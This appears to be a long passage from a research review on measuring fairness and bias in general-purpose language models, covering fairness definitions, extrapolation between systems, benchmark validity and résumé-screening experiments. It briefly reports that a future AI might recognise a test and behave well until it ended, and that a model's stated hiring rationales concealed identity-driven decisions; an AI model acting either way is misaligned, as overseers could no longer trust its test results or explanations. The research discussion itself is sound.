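Group measures also compare decisions, and a language model may not make any. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models answered questions about people from overlapping groups. Some questions did not give enough information to answer, and most models correctly replied that the answer was unknown. As a result, one measure of unfairness was close to zero for every model, while another often had no finite value because favourable answers were so rare. Because most models declined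 to guess, the researchers learned little about how the models would treat each group when they did answer.

### Similar people and imaginary people

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Its mathematical form is

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

where *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) are the results for two people, *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different the people are, and *L* is a fixed number. If two applicants are almost the same, their scores must be too.

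The result depends on *d*, the measure of how alike two people are. A bank might compare applicants by income and debt, though people could argue about the details. But two people who are alike as borrowers may be very different as patients or tenants, so a general-purpose model would need a different *d* for each use. Anthis and colleagues see no clear way to choose all these measures or to guarantee that a model applies the right one.

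Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same result if they had belonged to a different group. Auditors often try to check this by sending a model two requests that differ only in a name or another mark of identity, much as researchers have long done with fictitious job applications. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) audits GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 this way and calls the method counterfactual.

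Anthis and colleagues think changing the wording is not enough. If a woman had grown up as a man, she might have studied a different subject, taken fewer career breaks and written a different CV. To find out how a model would have treated her in that case, an auditor needs to know how gender affected the rest of her CV. Working this out is often hard for a single task, and one model would have to get it right for thousands.

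Paired requests that differ only in the applicant's name are still useful. If the model consistently answers them differently, it is reacting to the name. But matching answers are weaker evidence of fairness, because real applicants differ in much more than their names.

### Removing a characteristic from the model itself

AI systems represent words and people as long lists of numbers. Ideally, a fair representation keeps as much useful information as possible while revealing nothing about a sensitive characteristic. In the best-known work on this, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) examined word representations that a program had learned from Google News. They found a direction in the numbers that ran from "she" to "he", with "computer programmer" far towards the male end and "homemaker" towards the female end.

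One remedy is to set each word's position along the gender direction to zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that this mostly hid the bias, because words with similar gender associations remained close to one another along other directions. The method therefore had trouble removing even one bias from a fairly simple system.

General-purpose models pose a further problem because the same information can be harmful in one task and necessary in another. A bank may want a model to ignore gender, but a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant. Someone who wants help with an email about sexism at work also needs the model to distinguish the men from the women. Removing every potentially sensitive characteristic would leave the model of little use. According to Anthis and colleagues, existing methods cannot change an association for one task without disturbing others.

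Google's Gemini applied a remedy to the wrong requests. In February 2024, users found that it varied the race and gender of people in pictures even when they asked for historical soldiers or politicians who were almost all men of European descent. Variety would have been reasonable for a picture of "a doctor", but it made the historical pictures inaccurate.

### Producers and combined models

Some definitions of fairness protect the people who supply content. A search engine is fair to producers if it gives them an equitable share of attention, perhaps after allowing for how relevant their pages are. This definition can work for a chatbot that recommends coffee shops in San Francisco, since people will visit the shops. But if someone asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot can take the answer from several websites and send visitors to none of them, so the producers' shares are equal only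 because they are all zero.

Anthis and colleagues suggest treating the chatbot's owner as another party that takes value from the producers. This is more a new kind of harm than a failure of measurement, and it is fairly easy to study because researchers could count how many visits the websites lose.

Fairness can also disappear when developers combine models. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen CVs and another to grade interviews, and hires only people who pass both. Each model selects equally from both groups, passing half of group A and half of group B. In group A the same people pass both stages, so the employer hires 50% of the group. In group B only half of those who pass the first stage also pass the second, so it hires 25%.

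That could also happen with two narrow models, but it is more common with general-purpose ones because developers often chain them together, for example by using a chatbot to write the instructions for an image generator. In the Gemini case, outsiders could not easily tell how the program had turned a request into a picture.

### Assessing one use at a time

An organisation can assess whether a general-purpose model is fair in a particular use, even though nobody can guarantee that the model will treat everyone fairly in every use. A bank, for example, could decide whether it cares most about selection rates, error rates or precision, run the model on its own past applications, and compare that measure across groups of applicants. The result would be about as informative as an audit of purpose-built software, until the bank changed the model or its instructions.

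Anthis and colleagues recommend this kind of evaluation, and other researchers have designed tests around it. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes a benchmark that tests a specific chat system in a specific use with a specific set of imagined users, rather than assessing the safety of models "in general". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that developers can use existing techniques to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. It adds that for more capable systems, developers may have to limit each argument to a particular application.

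These proposals give Gebru and Torres part of what they want, because someone defines a use before testing. But the bank defines it, and the model stays general. The bank could instead build its own narrow system, which would be easier to examine and could not end up doing other tasks. Whether that is better probably depends on how much accuracy the bank would lose.

The main weakness of testing one use at a time is that there are so many uses. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says it is not feasible to evaluate them all. Banks and hospitals can afford audits, but when a manager asks a chatbot to help write a reference for an employee, no institution has defined the use and nobody will check the letter for bias.

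Testing before release cannot fill that gap either. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues that early tests of hypothetical uses can reveal risks but cannot replace tests of actual uses, and that someone must also monitor the real-world effects.

Records of real conversations could help a great deal. A company that keeps them has the list it lacked before release, and could draw a random sample from it as the bank did with its loans. Rare uses would still be hard to study, and the company would have to protect its users' privacy. Anthis and colleagues want developers to share information about actual use with outside researchers, who otherwise have to guess what people do with a model.

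Anthis and colleagues also suggest using AI to do some of the work. One model could simulate thousands of different users while another graded the answers against a list of fairness criteria. This would make it much easier to cover many uses and groups. But the grader could have the same biases as the model it is grading, a problem they call "bias all the way down". People, preferably from the groups concerned, would still have to check a sample of the grades.

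The word "impossibility" in the title of Anthis and colleagues' paper looks too strong. They acknowledge that they did not derive their claims mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems, and that nobody has measured how far a model can satisfy the existing ones. The proofs they cite, about conflicting measures and differing populations, also apply to narrow systems. Much of the difference between general-purpose and narrow models is in how much work it takes to assess them, and that work could fall as the tools improve.

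### Testing an ability without a use

Schools routinely test general abilities. Employers find a mathematics grade informative even though the exam is not tied to a particular use of the subject. Tests like the one by Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same idea to AI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical. They attribute the gap between test scores and real performance partly to models having seen the questions in training. They also cite Saxon and colleagues (2024), who argue that "holistic" benchmarks tend to be collections of specific tasks. Each task may measure something real without matching what users need.

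An exam grade also supports a broader conclusion about a person than about a model. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an employer can reasonably guess at skills the exam did not cover. AI models' abilities are more uneven, as GPT-5's scores on the ten-ability test showed.

Tests that don't assume a particular use for a system are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Betley, Tan and colleagues did not need to know what anyone would use a model for to expose the wider effects of training it on insecure code. But if the model's answers had all been harmless, they could not have concluded that it was safe to use in a hospital.

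Engineers deal with a similar limitation in other products. A steel mill measures the strength of its beams without knowing which buildings they will go into, and the builder then checks whether the beams can hold up a particular roof. Both steps are necessary. Steel is easier to assess than a language model, because its strength is well understood and a beam behaves much the same wherever it is used. Nobody has found a property of language models that is as simple to measure and as useful to the people who build with them.

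Some future AI systems may be impossible to test safely, for a reason unrelated to how general they are. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio argue in *Science* that governance should address this prospect. A system might be capable enough to do serious damage during a test, or to recognise the test and behave well until it ended. Giving the system a single, well-defined task would not solve either problem.

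## When a finding about one system supports a conclusion about another

If a system is unsafe to test or does not exist yet, any conclusion about its harms has to come from studying something else. Toxicologists routinely feed chemicals to rats to learn what might harm people, and economists try a welfare programme in one city before recommending it to another. Their methods are relevant to the dispute over narrow and general AI because the three positions disagree more about what we can conclude from the findings on COMPAS or face classifiers than about the findings themselves.

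### External validity

A result has external validity to the extent that it holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. Pearl and Bareinboim cite two definitions in *External Validity* (2014). Campbell and Stanley asked which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect extends to. Manski's narrower definition requires outcomes in a trial to have the same distribution as outcomes in the actual programme.

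*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes external validity from internal and construct validity. A study has internal validity if the treatment caused the observed difference, and construct validity if the study measured what it claims to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment on the health-care score has strong internal validity because they changed only the target, but it does not guarantee that a chatbot has the same fault.

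Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers list threats to external validity but rarely state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. Stating an assumption invites more criticism than listing threats, which looks prudent. Arguments about AI often have the same problem, because it is much easier to list the differences between a chatbot and a risk score than to say which ones matter.

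The simplest assumption is that a result carries over from one system to another unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this "simple induction" in his book *Across the Boundaries*. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this rule makes extrapolation easier to justify when researchers know less about the two systems, because they are aware of fewer differences. Conclusions about AI systems that do not exist would then be the easiest to justify, since researchers know the least about them.

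### The extrapolator's circle

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, argue for a much stricter standard, under which an animal can stand in for a human only if no difference between them affects the cause under study. It is not enough that both bodies perform the same function. Rats, pigs and humans all process phenol so that they can excrete it, but humans combine about 80% of it with sulphate, rats only 45%, and pigs hardly any. Even in rats and mice, cancer tests give the same result for only 70% of the chemicals tested on both.

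This standard leads to a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To be confident that no relevant difference exists, researchers must already understand the mechanism in humans, and by then they have little left to learn from the animal. Similarly, an auditor who wanted to show that a hiring program's bias also occurs in a chatbot would need to know how the chatbot treats applicants, and would then no longer need the evidence from the hiring program.

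For today's general-purpose models the circle is only a minor problem, because the auditor can test the chatbot. The older finding is still useful for deciding what to test. LaFollette and Shanks take a similar view of animal experiments, which they accept as a good source of hypotheses about people but not as tests of those hypotheses. The circle is a more serious problem for systems that nobody has built, because hypotheses about them can't be tested yet.

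Even a good track record is weak evidence about a new case unless the past cases were typical. LaFollette and Shanks imagine that rats and humans had reacted alike to 80% of the possible carcinogens tested so far. Those chemicals might not be typical, because they might all belong to one chemical family. Similarly, if a bias had carried over from each AI model to the next, but all those models only answered questions, that would be weak evidence about a model that runs a recruitment department.

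### Comparing part of the mechanism

Steel replies that researchers can work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare only the stages at which the two species are most likely to differ, so they do not need to know the whole mechanism in humans. Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. The most informative stage to compare is a late one through which every earlier influence has to pass. If that stage responds in the same way in both species, any earlier differences have not blocked the effect.

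His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who had consumed it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer, and an experiment on humans would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better guide to how the poison affects humans.

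Trott explains that human cells showed more of a particular kind of DNA damage than rat cells did, which suggests that the effect is at least as large in people as in rats. But the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so the dish might account for some of the difference.

AI researchers could use the same approach. If an older model's bias came from an association between a group and a trait, they could check whether a newer model has learned that association and whether it affects the model's decisions. They would not have to test every use of the newer model first.

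In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) argues that the method works less well for prediction. In the aflatoxin case, people had already consumed the poison and developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. Policymakers usually want to know the effect of something they have not yet tried. Free insecticide-treated bed nets, for example, reduce malaria where people hang them over their beds, but people elsewhere might use them for fishing. In a region where nobody has received a net, existing data cannot show which will happen.

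Researchers can still study parts of the chain. They can try the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net, though the answers may be unreliable. Forecasts about advanced AI can be partly checked in much the same way, by finding out whether companies still train models on skewed data or reward them for convenient stand-ins for the real goal. Explaining a chatbot's present behaviour is closer to the aflatoxin case, because the chatbot has already made the decisions and the task is to find their cause.

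### A drug that monkeys tolerated

Even a careful comparison of two systems can miss an important difference between them. On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that TeGenero was developing to treat autoimmune diseases and a form of cancer. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that monkeys had tolerated weekly doses of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller. Within minutes they began to have a violent immune reaction, and several of their organs failed. All six survived, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*.

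TeGenero had good reason to choose monkeys. The drug attaches to CD28, a receptor on certain immune cells, and TeGenero believed the part of the receptor outside the cell was identical in monkeys and humans. It had ruled out rodents because the drug attached poorly to their CD28. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* later confirmed the match in 25 monkeys but found that the drug did not set off the usual calcium signal in monkey cells. One explanation, described in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, is that in monkeys, the type of cell that drove the human reaction does not carry CD28.

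TeGenero had relied heavily on a match at an early stage, the point where the drug attaches. Steel recommends comparing a late stage, so the case does not refute his method, but it does show how convincing a partial match can look. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* calls the problem "masking", in which two species share one mechanism but one of them also has a second mechanism that changes the result. A chatbot could likewise learn from the same skewed data as an older classifier and then go through safety training that hides or reverses the effect.

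One safeguard is to test several dissimilar species, since their results are unlikely to be misleading in the same way. Testing several AI models gives less protection because many of them learn from overlapping text. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns against counting comparisons among related models as independent replications. A bias found in ten related chatbots may be much weaker evidence than the same bias found in ten unrelated systems.

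The TGN1412 trial is only one case. The Hastings Center's *The Utility of Basic Animal Research* observes that critics of animal research tend to list its failures and defenders tend to list its successes, and that neither list settles how useful the research is. Lists of AI harms that did or did not carry over from one system to another have the same limitation.

### The transport formula

Sometimes two populations respond in the same way but differ in their make-up. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of researchers who run a trial in Los Angeles, estimate a treatment's effect for each age group, and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the answer is

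*P*<sup>∗</sup>(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*<sup>∗</sup>(*z*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *x* is the treatment, and do(*x*) means that the researchers assign it, as opposed to observing who chose it;
- *y* is the outcome, such as recovery;
- *z* is an age group;
- *P*(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the probability of recovery in Los Angeles when researchers give the treatment to people in that age group;
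- *P*<sup>∗</sup>(*z*) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group, with the star marking anything that concerns New York;
- Σ<sub>*z*</sub> is an instruction to multiply those two numbers for each age group and add up the results;
- *P*<sup>∗</sup>(*y* | do(*x*)) is the probability of recovery in New York if everyone there received the treatment.

An auditor can use the same formula to apply the results of testing an AI model to its actual use. Suppose she sends a model pairs of job applications that are identical except for the name, which suggests that the applicant belongs to group A or group B. The name is *x*, a recommendation to interview is *y*, and the type of prompt is *z*. Simple prompts contain only the application, while detailed ones also describe the employer and the job. In her test 90% of the prompts are simple, but only 20% are when employers use the model. The numbers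 here are invented, though experiments on hiring have found a similar contrast.

| | Simple prompts | Detailed prompts | Average in the test | Average in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A recommended | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Group B recommended | 49% | 40% | 48.1% | 41.8% |
| Gap | 1 point | 10 points | 1.9 points | 8.2 points |

The test average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 points. The deployment average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 points. The model is the same in both cases and the auditor measured it correctly, but her test average is less than a quarter of the average gap that real applicants face.

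She can correct the figure because she recorded the two kinds of prompt separately. If she had published only the average of 1.9, readers could not have distinguished her model from one with a gap of 1.9 points on every prompt, which would still have a gap of 1.9 in deployment. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of results for individual test questions worsens the validity problems of AI tests. Without such results, nobody outside the testing team can reweight a score.

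### Where reweighting stops

The formula has no value for a kind of situation that nobody measured. Suppose 20% of real use consists of simple prompts, 50% of detailed prompts and 30% of long conversations, which the test left out. The first two contribute 0.2 + 5.0 = 5.2 points to the overall gap in favour of group A. The gap in conversations could in principle be anything from 100 points in favour of group B to 100 points in favour of A, so the overall gap could be anywhere from 24.8 points in favour of B to 35.2 in favour of A. An auditor can narrow the range by assuming that conversations resemble detailed prompts, but that assumption does not come from the formula.

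A changed mechanism is harder to notice, because the calculation still produces a number. Suppose the developer retrains the model after the audit, and detailed prompts now favour group B by 4 points. Calculating from the old results still gives a gap of 8.2 points in favour of A, but the true gap is 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3.0, or 3 points in favour of B.

Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: the mix of circumstances, the strength of each effect, and the structure of the mechanism. Reweighting corrects only for differences in the mix. If smaller classes help more where teachers are better, an economist can adjust the forecast for a district with weaker teachers. But extra tutoring might help pupils in one district and harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Adjusting for the number of pupils with tutors would then make the forecast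 worse.

Researchers can also reweight by the wrong variable. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and only age affects how people respond to the treatment. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but learn language skills earlier, the original result carries over unchanged, and adjusting for language skills would introduce an error. Researchers cannot tell from the language data alone whether the two cities differ in age. An auditor who sorts prompts by length could make the same mistake if the bias depends on what the prompts mention. If the model asks one group more questions during a conversation, the applicant's name partly determines the amount of detail, and the simple formula no longer applies.

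Pearl and Bareinboim draw diagrams that mark every mechanism on which two populations might differ. If researchers have to mark every mechanism, no finding about one population carries over to the other. They would have to mark nearly all of them when comparing COMPAS with a language model. Reweighting COMPAS's results cannot turn its error rate for black defendants into an error rate for Claude, because Claude would reach its ratings in a different way. Reweighting is better suited to applying test results for one model to the use of that same model.

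### Conditions for each kind of transfer

Even when a number measured in one system cannot be applied to another, the finding may still transfer in another sense. The table lists what each of the five senses requires.

| What transfers | What the two systems must share | Evidence that it transfers | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | A use in which the output can hurt people in that way | Documented cases in realistic use of the newer system | A thorough search of realistic uses finds none |
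| Cause | The steps that lead from the suspected cause to the harm | Changing only that cause in the newer system changes the harm | The harm stays the same without the cause |
| Size and direction | The same gap in each kind of situation, and a known mix of situations | A reweighted forecast matches the gap in use; for direction alone, the same group loses out | The forecast misses, or the gap reverses |
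| Test | The same link between score and harm, and the same behaviour in testing and in use | Worse scores go with more harm in use, in newer systems too | Scores improve while the harm does not |
| Remedy | The cause on which the remedy acts, with nothing that cancels its effect | A controlled trial reduces the harm itself | Only the score improves, or the harm moves elsewhere |

The kind of harm is the easiest thing to establish, because a few well-documented cases are enough. Establishing the cause takes an experiment, because two systems can disadvantage the same group for different reasons, just as rats and humans get rid of phenol by different routes.

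A remedy can fail even when it acts on the right cause. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes how compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, had almost no effect in rats because their livers made more of the enzyme it blocks. The company that discovered compactin nearly abandoned it, but the drug later worked in dogs and monkeys. In a somewhat similar case, Gonen and Goldberg found that removing gender from one direction in word representations left much of the bias in others.

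The last two columns are still empty for systems that nobody has built. A forecast about such systems depends on the second column and on whatever parts of those conditions researchers can check in advance.

### What benchmark scores can support

Most published evidence on bias in general-purpose models comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in nearly every paper. Only about half of the papers discussed whether the benchmark was valid. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that more than half of the benchmarks relied on a contested definition of what they measured, or on none. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 27% of the benchmarks used at least some material chosen for convenience, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Questions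 chosen for convenience may leave out situations that are common in use, and reweighting the included questions cannot make up for the missing ones.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. They reasoned that two tests of the same thing should rank the models in a similar order. Tests of reasoning and knowledge mostly did, but tests of bias often ranked the models differently.

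One bias test, BBQ, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report this accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, so a better score may reflect better reasoning with no change in bias.

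Results also depended more on a benchmark's design than on the group it concerned. A benchmark's results on gender were closer to its own results on race than to another benchmark's results on gender. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several things that need not occur together. They also did not control for general ability, which raises scores on many tests and may explain part of the BBQ result. Whatever the explanation, a good score on one bias test is poor evidence about other forms of bias.

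A valid test can still mislead when someone combines it with other evidence. Reynolds compares studies on five points: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In an invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. Neither figure measures how often the product misses a decisive ruling. If it does so in 20% of cases and nobody checks for omissions, a fifth of the finished memos are defective. In a real case, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries for two of the tools.

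Reynolds also shows that a combination can fail when all five points match. Reviewers might catch 90% of errors on average but miss the subtler errors of the models with the best scores. Similarly, recruiters might notice an old program's crude rejections but not a chatbot's slightly less enthusiastic references. An employer can avoid the problem by measuring the final shortlists directly, the kind of local study Reynolds often prefers.

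## Whether bias keeps its size and direction in general-purpose models

Measuring bias in each employer's final shortlists takes a lot of time and money. A developer would spend much less by measuring bias once, in the model itself, and predicting from that how the model will treat people in each use. This works only if a model's biases carry over to its uses, an assumption known as the bias transfer hypothesis. Researchers usually test it by comparing intrinsic bias, measured in the model before anyone adapts it, with extrinsic bias, measured in the model's results on a task.

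Early tests mostly counted against the hypothesis, and some later ones supported it. Even where the hypothesis holds, a bias may change in size, and experiments on hiring show that it can also change direction.

### Early tests on language

Much of the early research measured bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) cite a survey in which a third of papers on bias in language technology concerned embeddings. Yet they knew of no study confirming that less biased embeddings led to fairer software.

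To test whether bias in word embeddings (intrinsic bias) predicts bias in the software that uses them (extrinsic bias), researchers trained embeddings with two common programs, word2vec and fastText. They measured intrinsic bias by checking, for example, whether male words lay closer than female words to words about careers. They then used the embeddings in software for two tasks, detecting hate speech and working out whom a pronoun refers to. Repeating this with embeddings they had made more or less biased gave them hundreds of trained models to compare. Intrinsic and extrinsic bias had a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, but in most they had no correlation or a negative one.

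Part of the problem was measurement. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words for the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics, and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but little or none for hate speech. A correlation can also depend too much on such matching. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic metric that had correlated strongly with several extrinsic ones, and found that the correlation disappeared when the intrinsic metric used a different set of sentences.

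Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the "bias transfer hypothesis" in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested it on RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than current ones, which they fine-tuned (trained further on examples of a particular task). One task was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and the other was to flag toxic comments.

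Steed and colleagues altered the model's intrinsic bias before fine-tuning, in some cases by replacing everything it had learned with random numbers. These changes had little effect on the model's bias after fine-tuning. However much gender bias they removed beforehand, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one.

Intrinsic and extrinsic bias correlated in the unaltered model, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But the fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation. Both the original training text and the biographies came from a society with few female surgeons, so the model could have learned the same association from either. Still, balancing the number of men and women in each occupation's biographies did not remove the bias from the pretrained model. Steed and colleagues suggest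 that balancing changes how often women appear but not how the biographies describe them.

### Image models

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, published the same year, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that bias often did survive fine-tuning in image classifiers. They trained models to label faces as old or young, using celebrity photographs in which most of the men were old and most of the women young. After they retrained the last layer of each network on a balanced set of faces, the models still tended to label men as old and women as young.

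Fine-tuning corrects how a model responds to a feature only if that feature appears in the new examples, because otherwise nothing in the training pushes the response to change. For instance, Salman and colleagues took models that had learned to recognise tennis balls, among many other things, and fine-tuned them on a set of categories that did not include tennis balls. A yellow circle pasted onto test pictures still skewed these models' answers, but it had no such effect on models trained only on the new categories.

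How much of the network was retrained also mattered. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues planted an artificial bias by adding a yellow square to some pictures of dogs. Retraining only the last layer on balanced new data could not fully remove the bias, but retraining the whole network could.

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, studied 29 versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. They compared bias before and after adapting the models to answer questions about pictures and write captions. They found no consistent pattern across 28 combinations of measures and characteristics. The models' internal representations became more alike during adaptation, which would have weakened the effect of their initial biases.

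### Models that people adapt by prompting

Most people who use a large language model never retrain it. They adapt it by prompting, or describing the task in words. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias carries over when a model is adapted this way. It used two versions of Llama 3, one of Falcon and one of Mistral, with between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

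Sivakumar and colleagues' main test has 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. The model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". Earlier studies had generally used different measures for intrinsic and extrinsic bias, but Sivakumar and colleagues used this one for both. They first looked at how the model completed the sentences by itself, and then gave it the same sentences as multiple-choice questions.

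Across 40 occupations, the correlation was at least 0.94 in every model. Tests of other characteristics gave correlations of at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, but it doesn't measure how far they lean. In the larger Llama model, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% when the researchers added a simple prompt, so the pattern carried over at less than half its original size. Sivakumar and colleagues also don't claim that the intrinsic bias caused the extrinsic one. Their two tests use the same sentences and the same model, so the high correlation is weaker evidence about less similar tasks, such as decisions on real job applications.

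Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected their negative result to last, reasoning that if the two kinds of bias did not correlate in simple embeddings, adding more layers was unlikely to change that. But later models differed in more than complexity, because people could also adapt them by prompting. Steed and colleagues had found that fine-tuning could partly overwrite a model's earlier biases, and prompting involves no fine-tuning. A finding about models adapted in one way may therefore not hold for models adapted in another. It is hard to say how much the switch to prompting explains, because Sivakumar and colleagues also changed the type of model, its size and the measure of bias.

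Newer models have produced a negative result even with prompting. Abdullah X's *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class background. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points between more and less prestigious schools or universities that a person with a given surname might have attended. Gemini gave the prestigious ones 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones.

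The same models then scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Changing only the surname made practically no difference to the scores from five models, and the results for the other three were borderline or too imprecise to tell. Models with stronger associations did not reliably favour elite surnames more (a correlation of 0.20), although eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

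These results are compatible with those of Sivakumar and colleagues if stereotypes matter most when a model has little other evidence. Abdullah X's applicants came with four kinds of relevant evidence, but in half of the sentences about occupations, the pronoun could refer to either person. When prompted, the smaller Llama model had an average bias of 48.7% on those sentences but only 7.3% on the ones with a clear answer. That pattern would be a problem for employers, who often have to choose between applicants who look equally good.

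### From Amazon's screener to chatbots

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The program was trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers made the program ignore those terms, but it might still have discriminated in other ways.

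Researchers can test a language model for hiring bias by giving it pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. In a 2004 test of human employers, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. In early tests of language models, a simple instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove most of the bias.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work in more realistic conditions. They used résumés from 111 information-technology workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They tested commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude) and downloadable versions of Gemma and Mistral.

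Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. When the prompt contained only the instruction and a résumé, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added a real company's name, the location of the job and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

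The gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Mistral's gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. The table shows how the racial gap in the commercial models changed with the prompt.

| Prompt | Form of answer | Gap in favour of Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé and anti-bias instruction | Yes or no | Close to zero |
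| The same, with details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| The same, with details about Meta | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | None measurable |
| The same, with an instruction to accept only the top 10% | Brief reasoning, then yes or no | The gap returned |

An employer who tested only the first or third kind of prompt would have concluded that the models were fair. The gaps also varied with the wording of the anti-bias instruction and reached 15 points in some combinations.

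The bias stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed the passages praising diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which suggests those passages weren't the main cause. The bias also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been about 10 points more likely to interview Black candidates and women. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity for 63 résumés, and none of its explanations for those decisions gave race or gender as a reason.

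In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a résumé from "Tamika Williams" and rejected the same résumé from "Todd Baker". Both explanations mentioned the candidate's government and military background, but the first described Williams's skills as transferable, while the second counted Baker's lack of experience at modern technology companies against him. A manager who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

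These were still simulations that covered one field of work, usually lacked a detailed job description, and compared only Black with white and male with female candidates. Adding a few realistic details had already changed the result, so adding others might change it again.

### Different questions, different losers

Studies from 2026 confirm that candidates' identities affect how language models judge them, but differ on which candidates are disadvantaged. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, with 12 pairs of male and female names. Résumés with women's names scored on average 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. The bias was similar for finance managers, doctors, nurses and secretaries, even though men hold most senior jobs in Japan.

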